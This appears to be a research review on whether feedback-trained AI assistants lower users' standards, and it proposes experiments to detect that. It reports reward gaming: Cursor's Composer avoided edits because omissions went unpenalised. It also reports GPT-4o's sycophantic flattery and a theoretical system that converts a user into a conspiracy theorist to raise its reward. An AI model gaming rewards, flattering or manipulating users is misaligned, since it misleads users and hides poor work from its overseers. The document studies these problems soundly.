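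The smaller weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by about 4%. The larger weight raised hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness by about 16%. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so even the 28% rise added fewer than three hearts per 10,000 messages.

Both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. In the version with the larger weight, 2.8% of replies contained "bye", up from 0.72%, because people had often given hearts at the end of a conversation. The replies became more cheerful but hardly changed in length, so there is no sign that users were rewarding shorter answers. The experiment didn't measure whether the new versions changed what users wanted.

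Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs a much faster loop. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning programmers' reactions into rewards and releasing a new version of the Composer model as often as every five hours. Composer once learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward function did not penalise it for code it never wrote. The number of edits fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward. Rewards based on users' reactions likewise fail to penalise omissions that users overlook.

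A model can also improve by doing less. Cursor reports that another model trained on user reactions made 21% fewer code suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. The acceptance rate alone would not have shown that the model had improved, because it would also rise if the model withheld suggestions that people needed.

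### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user approval making a model worse is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

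The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

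User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Trial users seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then and followed the users' preference. It says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, gives a different account. It reports that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that the update was too sycophantic, but that the update won the trials because users came back more often.

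A company can therefore build users' preferences into a model without training on their ratings. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares releasing only updates that pass a user-retention test to taking a step of reinforcement learning. The comparison is sound, but choosing among a few finished versions optimises a model much less than adjusting it over thousands of training steps.

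The episode does not show that users' standards had fallen. People in short experiments preferred a sycophantic assistant from the first session, so the trial users could have liked the update without earlier exposure to sycophancy. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, which left little time for it to change what people wanted.

### A gain that disappeared after correction

If raters' standards change between two rounds of training, a developer can mistake the change for progress in the model. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tested whether judgments change over time with 63 researchers at Duke University. In each of two waves, typically about three weeks apart, every participant rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea from a recent paper in their field. The human-written idea was the same in both waves, so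 it served as a fixed reference. Participants scored each idea on overall quality and eight specific qualities, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

After the first wave, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to match the participants' ratings. The evaluator then chose six new ideas for each person from the same pool of 100 as the first six. The new selections scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the rating of an unchanged human-written idea also rose, by 0.44 points. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on that idea, ratings of the AI ideas showed no improvement and had fallen by 0.16 points.

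The control idea's rise was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The study is therefore weak evidence that the researchers as a group became more lenient. The corrected result is also imprecise (interval −0.77 to 0.45), so a modest real gain is still possible.

The correction could also have removed too much. Participants saw the control idea twice, and if it seemed clearer the second time, its rating would have risen for a reason that did not apply to new AI ideas. An average of 2.78 of the six AI ideas in the second wave were also repeats. When Zhang and colleagues excluded these repeats, the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain was 0.12, which was again not statistically significant.

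Participants did not detectably change how much importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. Even if their leniency shifted, their idea of a good research proposal seems to have stayed much the same. The experiment tuned only the selection of ideas, not the model that wrote them, but it still shows why a developer needs an unchanged item in each round of ratings. The 0.29-point gain looked convincing until the researchers compared it with an unchanged item.

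### Whose preferences count

Suppose that in January a user called Maya wants all four relevant facts in an answer about her tenancy. By December, after months of incomplete answers, she is happy with three. A developer who wants the assistant to satisfy Maya has to choose between her January preference and her December one.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one fixed rule to score every action. In their model, the score also depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

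In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self would score the first step at −100, but once converted he scores each further step at +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores, it gets a higher total by converting him whenever there are at least three steps. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the system adds up scores given by different versions of Bob.

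Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each can either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The table applies five of them to Maya.

| Whose judgement counts | What Maya gets in December | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's at each moment | Three facts | Training can gain by making her easier to please |
| Maya's at the end | Three facts | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
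| Maya's at the start | Four facts | She gets four even if she had good reason to change her mind |
| Maya's as it would have been without the assistant | Four facts, unless her standard would have fallen anyway | It ignores ways the assistant could improve her judgement |
| Every version of Maya, each of whom must be at least as well off as with no assistant | Possibly either answer | In harder cases, it may allow no action at all |

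Standard RLHF has been likened to serving the final self, meaning the person as they are after the interaction, because people judge answers after reading them. Collecting fresh ratings does not necessarily correct for the system's influence, because someone whose wants it has already changed may ask for more of the same.

Later work has mostly made the question more precise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers should follow some changes in moral preferences and ignore others, so they need to know why a preference changed. For example, Maya may want three facts instead of four because she has learned the fourth, or because she has forgotten that it matters. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that checking whether a system satisfies people's stated preferences cannot show whether it respects their choices or has shaped what they want.

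A technical fix can determine whether older or newer ratings count more without anyone discussing the choice. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method for drifting preferences that gives old ratings exponentially less weight, which limits the error from relying on outdated data. If each rating lost a tenth of its weight every month, a year-old rating would count for about 28% as much as a new one. The method would then strongly favour Maya's December ratings over her much earlier ones, which is right if she has learned something but wrong if poor answers have led her to accept less.

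The conflict over omissions is usually milder than in Bob's case. The later Maya would spend a little extra time reading a full answer, but the earlier Maya could lose her deposit if the answer were incomplete. An assistant could satisfy both by putting the three facts first and the deadline just below them.

### What can break the loop

Developers can use trained raters instead of relying on ordinary users' approval. Instructions can tell these raters which facts to look for, so their standards need not fall when users become more tolerant. In Meta's experiment, a score based on such raters' choices counterbalanced the hearts. However, Han and colleagues adopted user feedback because they doubted that trained raters represent ordinary users. Raters may also use AI assistants themselves, and those without expertise can miss the same omissions as everyone else.

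Written rubrics are more stable. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Constitutional AI, a method in which feedback comes from a written set of principles. A rule that every tenancy answer must include the relevant deadlines stays the same even if users get used to answers without them. Developers can still weaken the rule later, and AI graders often overlook omissions unless they check each needed fact separately.

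Side-by-side comparisons protect training from a lower threshold for accepting answers. In the usual models, as Shapira and colleagues set out, the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards, which stays the same if the person becomes equally lenient towards both. Amir, who accepted three facts because he expected no better, would still choose the answer with four. But comparisons don't protect training from a lower standard or careless reading. Beth thinks three facts are enough and might prefer the shorter answer, while Carlos might not notice the difference. Comparisons also can't reward a fact that both answers leave out.

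Competition lets users see better answers elsewhere. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analysed 668,000 Reddit posts about AI systems. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. For Anthropic, it fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% two years later. People who post on Reddit evidently distinguish between providers and do not simply become easier to please, although they complain about far more than incomplete answers. Competition can also make things worse if companies compete for return visits, as the GPT-4o trials suggest.

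Shifted standards can also improve the next model. Voters on Chatbot Arena came to judge unchanged models more harshly, and training on stricter judgments like theirs would favour better answers.

### Has anyone seen the whole loop?

Nobody has observed the full loop for completeness or directness in a deployed assistant. Observing it would require evidence that a release lowered users' demands, that their new ratings changed the next model's training, and that the next model gave poorer answers as a result.

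Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked in the WildChat conversations for a related loop, in which models learn people's views and repeat them back. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. The trend in variety turned downwards after each of three model updates. This would fit such a loop, but they call it early-stage evidence and are not certain what caused the drops. Over the whole period, variety fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. The study measured what people wrote about, not how good an answer they required.

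The closest real case concerns tone. GPT-4o had been available for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Some users had built their work around the older model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, found that these users described GPT-5 as less creative, less nuanced and unreliable for complex work. OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back, and OpenAI (2026) later wrote that feedback from users who preferred its warmth and style had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

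People accustomed to one release had therefore influenced later ones. But using GPT-4o may not have created their taste for warmth, since people who already liked a warm style may have been the most attached to GPT-4o. They were also a small group by the end, when only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. And they had rejected a new model that they considered worse, rather than coming to accept less.

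## Tests that could detect a falling standard

When satisfaction scores rise after a release, the assistant may have improved, or users may have begun to demand less. The scores can't show which, because they depend on both the answers and the standards users apply to them.

Satisfaction ratings may not reveal a falling standard, because users can be satisfied with a poor answer if they expected no better. People also change how they use a rating scale. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. Retention is also hard to interpret, since people may stay with an assistant out of habit, because it stores their past conversations, or because they know of nothing better. When dissatisfied users leave, those who remain seem easier to please. Success rates also rise if users stop making hard requests.

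Even taken together, these figures don't show whether the assistant has improved or users have become less demanding, because either change would raise them. To tell the two apart, researchers need to hold constant something that varies in ordinary use, such as the answer people judge or the facts missing from it.

### Judging the same answer twice

The simplest test uses a reference that doesn't change, such as a saved answer that people judge in January and again in July. Unchanged models served as the reference on Chatbot Arena, where subtracting their shared drift removed most of the apparent decline. Chen and colleagues point out that a saved answer to a saved question would be a stricter reference, because the Arena's models kept receiving new prompts.

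Asking people to rate the same answer twice can give misleading results, because they may remember the answer and repeat their old rating, or may have learned in the meantime which fact it omits. Researchers can avoid this by using two matched sets of answers. Half of the participants judge set A in January and set B in July, and the other half do the reverse. Every answer then gets ratings at both dates, but no participant sees the same answer twice.

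A saved answer can also go out of date. Advice on tenancy law may become wrong when the law changes, and users would be right to rate it lower. The test therefore needs questions whose correct answers won't change during the study.

Frozen references detect drift in a group better than drift in one person. In the Duke study of research ideas, one person's rating of the unchanged idea had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before Zhang and colleagues could be confident of a real change.

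A clear rise in a group's ratings could mean that people demand less, read less closely or use the scale more generously. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people which answer in each pair is better and whether each is acceptable. People who accept more thin answers than before but prefer the complete ones can still recognise a complete answer.

### Described answers as a yardstick

Frozen references require everyone to judge the same answers, but people's own conversations all differ. Survey researchers face a similar problem when they ask people about their own lives. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed a solution called anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several fictional people, each described in a few sentences.

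King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed their governing party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China. Respondents then rated how much say five characters who lacked clean drinking water had. One lived among neighbours who were about to elect a candidate who had promised to help. Another could not vote, believed nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When King and colleagues compared respondents by how they rated themselves relative to the characters, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

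Users of AI assistants could rate how complete their assistant's recent answers have been, then rate three described answers to the tenant's question. The three answers would contain one, two and three of the four facts the tenant needs. Here are hypothetical ratings from one user, on a five-point scale.

| What the user rates | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Described answer with one fact | 1 | 2 |
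| Described answer with two facts | 2 | 4 |
| Described answer with three facts | 4 | 5 |
| The user's own assistant | 3 | 4 |

The assistant's rating rose from 3 to 4, but it fell relative to the described answers. In January the user placed it between the two-fact and three-fact answers, and in December level with the two-fact answer. King and colleagues turn such comparisons into a new scale, which with three vignettes has seven steps, from below the lowest vignette (1) to above the highest (7). The assistant fell from 5 to 4 on that scale.

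King and colleagues wanted to remove differences in how people use a scale. A test for a falling standard has to keep those differences, because the rise in the ratings of the described answers is the finding. The ratings alone can't show whether the user now wants fewer facts or just gives higher marks.

The method rests on two assumptions. "Response consistency" means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves and for the vignettes. A user who likes an assistant might break this assumption by forgiving a gap in its answer that they would criticise in a vignette. "Vignette equivalence" means that everyone understands the descriptions in the same way. Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, tested both assumptions on widely used health vignettes, with data from 52,388 people in ten countries.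 The results for response consistency were encouraging, but people from different countries and social groups seemed to read the same description as showing different levels of health. The paper's example is a yearly visit to the doctor, which could suggest sensible prevention in a rich country and frequent illness in a poor one.

Long-term users and beginners could interpret "the answer covers the main points" differently. Naming the facts an answer contains, such as a deadline, should reduce the difference, though a beginner may still not know why the deadline matters.

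### Judging the past by today's standard

Health researchers have studied changing standards for decades, because seriously ill patients sometimes report that their quality of life is stable or improving. They call a change in what a self-rating means "response shift". Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, attribute it to changes in a person's internal standards, values or idea of quality of life.

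Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, illustrate a change in internal standards with someone who rates their back pain at 5 out of 10, then rates the same pain at 3 after experiencing the severe pain of renal colic. If an AI assistant user's values changed, they might begin to care more about speed than completeness. Or they might redefine "complete" to mean answering the literal question rather than covering everything they need to act.

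The usual test for a change in internal standards is the "then-test", which Vanier and colleagues credit to Howard and colleagues in 1979. After a training programme meant to reduce dogmatism, people had rated themselves as more dogmatic, even though interviews suggested the programme had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that participants had changed their standard for dogmatism, so they proposed that people rate themselves after such a programme and then immediately re-rate their earlier selves by the standard they now held.

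Suppose a user rates an assistant's answers 6 out of 10 in January and 7 in December. In December, the user also looks back and rates January's answers an 8.

$$\text{change in standard} = \text{then-test} - \text{first rating} = 8 - 6 = 2$$

$$\text{change in the answers} = \text{latest rating} - \text{then-test} = 7 - 8 = -1$$

If the user remembers January accurately, they have become two points more lenient and the answers have become one point worse, even though the raw ratings rose by one point.

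Remembering an earlier state accurately is hard. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, had 24 cancer patients think aloud as they answered questions before and after radiotherapy. The then-test asked them to rate their earlier condition from memory. Patients considered the right period and described their condition as they had at the time in only 60 of 162 then-test answers. One 78-year-old man with cancer of the oesophagus was asked about the week before his first interview, but recalled how healthy he had felt before his diagnosis.

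People also fill gaps in memory with their beliefs about how things change. A user who assumes that AI has improved enormously may remember January's answers as worse than they were and give them a 4. The then-test would suggest that the user had become stricter. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* describes an attempt to adjust older hospital patients' then-test answers for faulty recall. But *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a more recent study of knee ligament surgery, notes that there is still no valid method for separating faulty recall from a real change in standards. Its researchers ignored any shift smaller than a tenth of the scale.

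Studies of AI users have an advantage here because chat histories preserve the original answers. A researcher can show a user what the assistant wrote in January and ask for a new rating, which gives the then-test a fixed reference from the user's own experience.

Response shift seems to be real but modest. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 150 studies in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* and found that 130 had detected it. That share overstates the evidence, because the studies checked for an average of about 32 effects each. If each check had a 5% risk of a false positive and the checks were independent, a study would have about an 80% chance of detecting at least one effect even if nothing had changed. But 16% of all 4,868 checks were positive, about three times what chance would produce. Typical changes in internal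 standards were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. Serious illness disrupts people's lives more than using a chatbot does, so the change in AI users could well be smaller.

### Rating an answer again after using it

The consequences of leaving something out of an answer often appear after the conversation has ended. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that asks people to rate an answer when they finish a conversation about a topic such as travel or shopping. If they later open a related email, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows them the original question and answer and asks whether they would now rate the answer differently.

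Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 answers twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust ratings changed for 40 answers and fell for 32 of those. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it was no longer in force.

The fall in trust was the only statistically significant difference, and it was barely significant (*p* = 0.045). The 71 pairs of ratings came from only eight people, so a few individuals could have produced much of the pattern. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully tell whether people judged more accurately the second time, had changed their expectations or were influenced by hindsight. Being asked so often may also have changed the participants. One said the repeated questions had made them more wary of the assistant's praise.

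Two weeks is far too short to show a falling standard, but a longer study could use the same method. Suppose that after a year, users rate incomplete answers higher when they first read them, but rate them as low as ever once the missing fact has caused trouble. These users still care about the fact, but have probably become less careful readers or more willing to take a chance. If their later ratings had also risen, it would be more likely that their standard had fallen. The method would miss any omission whose consequences users never discover or never connect with the assistant.

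### Planted omissions

Researchers can create omissions themselves instead of waiting for one to cause trouble. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to separate a change in what people will accept from a change in how closely they read. For example, researchers could collect complete answers to everyday questions, remove one needed fact from half of them, and ask people to flag every answer that lacks something they would need.

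Psychologists analyse such data with signal detection theory. It combines the share of incomplete answers that people flag (the hit rate, *H*) with the share of complete answers that they flag by mistake (the false-alarm rate, *F*):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Sensitivity, *d′*, is how well users tell incomplete answers from complete ones. The criterion, *c*, is how reluctant they are to flag any answer. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. 80% of the curve lies below 0.84 and 20% lies below −0.84, so users who flag 80% of incomplete answers and 20% of complete ones have a sensitivity of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and a criterion of 0.

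| | Incomplete answers flagged | Complete answers flagged | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Later, if users are more reluctant to flag | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Later, if users are worse at telling answers apart | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

Each change reduces the share of incomplete answers that users flag from 80% to 60%. A company that planted only incomplete answers could not tell which change had occurred, so the test also needs complete answers.

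The criterion can also shift because users read less closely, so a shift does not prove that they want less. People who start skimming may miss more gaps while flagging no more of the complete answers than before. If they then flag 60% of incomplete answers and still flag 20% of complete ones, sensitivity falls to 1.09 and the criterion rises to 0.29.

Predictions can also move the criterion. If missing a gap is as costly as raising a false alarm, people will make the fewest costly mistakes by setting their criterion at

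$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where *p* is the share of answers they expect to be incomplete. With a sensitivity of 1.66, someone who expects half of the answers to be incomplete should set it at 0. Someone who expects 28% should set it at 0.57, almost the same shift as in the table, even if they want just as much from an answer.

After weeks of incomplete answers, people in an experiment may expect more gaps and so flag more answers, which could hide a fall in their standard. Telling everyone in advance what share of the test answers is incomplete should reduce this problem.

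A lower standard can look like poor sensitivity. Beth, who thinks that three facts are enough, sees no difference in quality between answers with and without the deadline. She would flag both equally often, so her measured sensitivity to this omission would be zero.

Researchers therefore also need to measure what people want. After the flagging task, they can reveal each missing fact and ask whether the participant would have wanted it. They can also offer a fuller version of the answer to participants who are willing to wait a minute for it. A person whose standard has fallen won't care about the fact even when it takes no effort to get. Dina, who saw the gap but thought asking a follow-up was too much trouble, would welcome the fact but might not wait for it. Carlos, who missed the gap, would probably wait.

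Like ratings, these measures are too imprecise to detect a falling standard in one person. If someone judges twenty answers of each kind in each of two tests, the margin of error on the change in their criterion is about 0.66, larger than the 0.58 shift in the table.

### Time away from AI

If months of thin answers have lowered someone's standard, a break from AI might restore it. A break is also one of the few ways to experiment on people who already use AI every day. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or fourteen days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

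Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the comparison group (by 0.10 standard deviations), and the difference was still there two weeks after the break. They also measured well-being, social life, work and AI use, but not what people accept in an answer. Their experiment shows that a long break is practical, since 81% of the 263 people in the two-week group who completed the final survey had kept to the ban.

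Researchers could ask people to flag gaps in answers and list the facts a good answer needs, before and after a two-week break from AI assistants. If people flagged more gaps and listed more facts after the break, regular use had probably been lowering their standards. If nothing changed, either use had not affected their standards or the effect lasts longer than two weeks.

During a break from AI, however, some participants asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have put to an assistant. Thorough answers from a knowledgeable colleague could raise someone's standard, and vague ones could lower it, even if the break itself had no effect. Researchers would need to record where people turned for help.

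The people who take part may also be unusual. Everyone in the experiment was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the people who depend on it most. Participants' self-reports need checking too. Two weeks after the break, the fourteen-day group reported using AI less than the comparison group did, but the usage records participants shared showed no statistically significant difference.

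### One study that combines the tests

Chen and colleagues propose exposing people to stronger or weaker AI and then having everyone rate the same saved answers. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a small experiment with a similar structure. Participants made six decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. The researchers then compared how readily the two groups accepted advice on two more decisions. The whole session took about 15 minutes.

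A test of falling standards would have to last much longer. Researchers could randomly assign people to use one of four versions of a study assistant for six weeks. Each version's answers would be either complete or missing one needed fact, and either plain or with an empty hedge added. The incomplete answers should be as long as the complete ones, with harmless detail in place of the missing fact, so that people don't just get used to shorter answers.

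Everyone then takes the same test, in this order:

1. For each new question, participants list what a good answer should contain and predict how much of it the assistant will supply.
2. They flag incomplete answers in a mixed set, knowing what share is incomplete.
3. They rate plain and needlessly hedged versions of the same facts for directness.
4. They see what was missing, say whether they wanted it, and choose whether to wait for fuller answers.

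The test questions must cover topics that the assistant never discussed. Otherwise, people who had received complete answers would list more facts simply because they had learned them.

The lists of what an ideal answer contains measure the standard most directly. Sawatzky and colleagues describe a similar method, in which patients rate both their ideal and their actual quality of life. Almost everyone would probably say that an ideal answer is complete, so a list of its contents should reveal more than a rating.

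Each explanation predicts a different set of results.

| What has fallen or loosened | Facts listed in advance | Sensitivity | Criterion | Wants the missing fact if it is free | Waits for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard | Fewer | Same or lower | Same or higher | Less often | Less often |
| Only the acceptance threshold | Same | Same | Higher | As before | Less often |
| Only scrutiny | Same | Lower | Same or higher | As before | As before |
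| Only the use of the word "incomplete" | Same | Same | Higher | As before | As before |

After the test, half of the people in each group stop using AI for two weeks while the other half keep using their version of the assistant. Everyone then takes a matched test with new questions. Without the people who continue for comparison, researchers could mistake the effect of practice at the test for the effect of the break.

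### How many people it would take

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a reasonable target, given the changes in health studies and the similar effects of three weeks with a sycophantic assistant. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two equal groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For *d* = 0.2, that is about 393. The study could therefore compare everyone who received complete answers with everyone who received incomplete ones using fewer than 800 people, or about 197 for each version of the assistant.

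It takes many more people to learn whether hedging changes the effect of incomplete answers. Researchers would have to compare the effect among people who received plain answers with the effect among those who received hedged ones. This difference between differences combines four averages, each with its own random error, so the formula becomes

$$n_{\text{cell}} = \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

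For *d* = 0.2, each of the four versions needs about 784 people, or roughly 3,140 in all.

The smaller study would also have too few people to detect an effect reliably if only plain omissions had one. If incomplete answers lower the standard by 0.2 when they are plain and not at all when they are hedged, the average effect is 0.1. Detecting that takes about 1,570 people on each side, which is again about 3,140 in total.

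Testing everyone before the six weeks begin would reduce the number of participants needed. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the earlier score cuts the required sample by 36%, to about 2,000. But the early test might teach people to look for missing facts. Researchers could check this by giving it to only some participants.

### People who drop out

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 442 of the 625 participants (71%) completed the survey two weeks after the break. A study that lost people at the same rate would have to recruit about 4,400 to finish with 3,140.

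Uneven dropout is more dangerous than high dropout. For example, a study might start with two groups in which half the people would flag a certain incomplete answer. During the study, 10 of every 100 people with the complete assistant leave, five who would flag the answer and five who wouldn't. With the incomplete assistant, 25 of every 100 leave, including 20 who would flag the answer, because the gaps annoy them. Among those who remain, 50% of the complete group and 40% of the incomplete group flag the answer. Although nobody's standard has changed, this gap of about 0.2 standard deviations matches the effect the study is designed to detect.

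Payment can also affect who stays in a study. Zhao and colleagues lost 14% of the fourteen-day group before the final survey but 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the bonus was $80 for the long break and $5.71 for the short one. A study of standards should pay every group the same and offer people who quit a separate payment for taking the final test. It should also report how the result would change if the people who dropped out had been especially demanding.

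### Protecting participants

Researchers who plant omissions in an assistant's answers are withholding information that people need. It would be wrong to leave a deadline out of an answer to a real tenant, or a drug interaction out of an answer to a real patient. Researchers could keep to low-stakes subjects such as recipes and day trips, or have participants advise a fictional person. People may care less about a fictional person's deposit than about their own, so the study would probably underestimate how carefully they check when the stakes are high.

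Consent is also a problem, because anyone who knows that the assistant leaves out facts will look for gaps. Participants could agree in advance to use an assistant whose answers vary in quality, and be told the details afterwards. Researchers should then also supply everything the answers left out.

If the experiment lowered some participants' standards, as the claim predicts, a list of the missing facts might not restore them. The researchers should then give those participants complete answers for a period and test them again to see whether their standards have recovered.

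A company could run a similar study more cheaply by shortening its answers to some customers. Those customers would make real decisions without facts they needed, and they would not have agreed to take part.

### What simulated users cannot replace

Researchers could rehearse the study with language models playing the part of users. Thousands of these simulated users could finish it in an afternoon. Researchers could use the rehearsal to find confusing instructions, or they could simulate users whose standards fall by a known amount and check that the analysis recovers that amount.

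A simulated user's standard falls only if its instructions or training make it fall. Six weeks of incomplete answers don't change a fixed model. They are only text in its prompt, and the model produces a plausible reply for a person with that history. If the people who wrote its training text mostly assumed that everyone gets used to poor service, the simulated users may become tolerant whether or not real users would.

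Simulated users also have no real deposit to lose or moving deadline to meet, so they can't show how much checking people will do when they are worried or busy. Their sensitivity to missing facts would come from the model and may be quite different from a person's.
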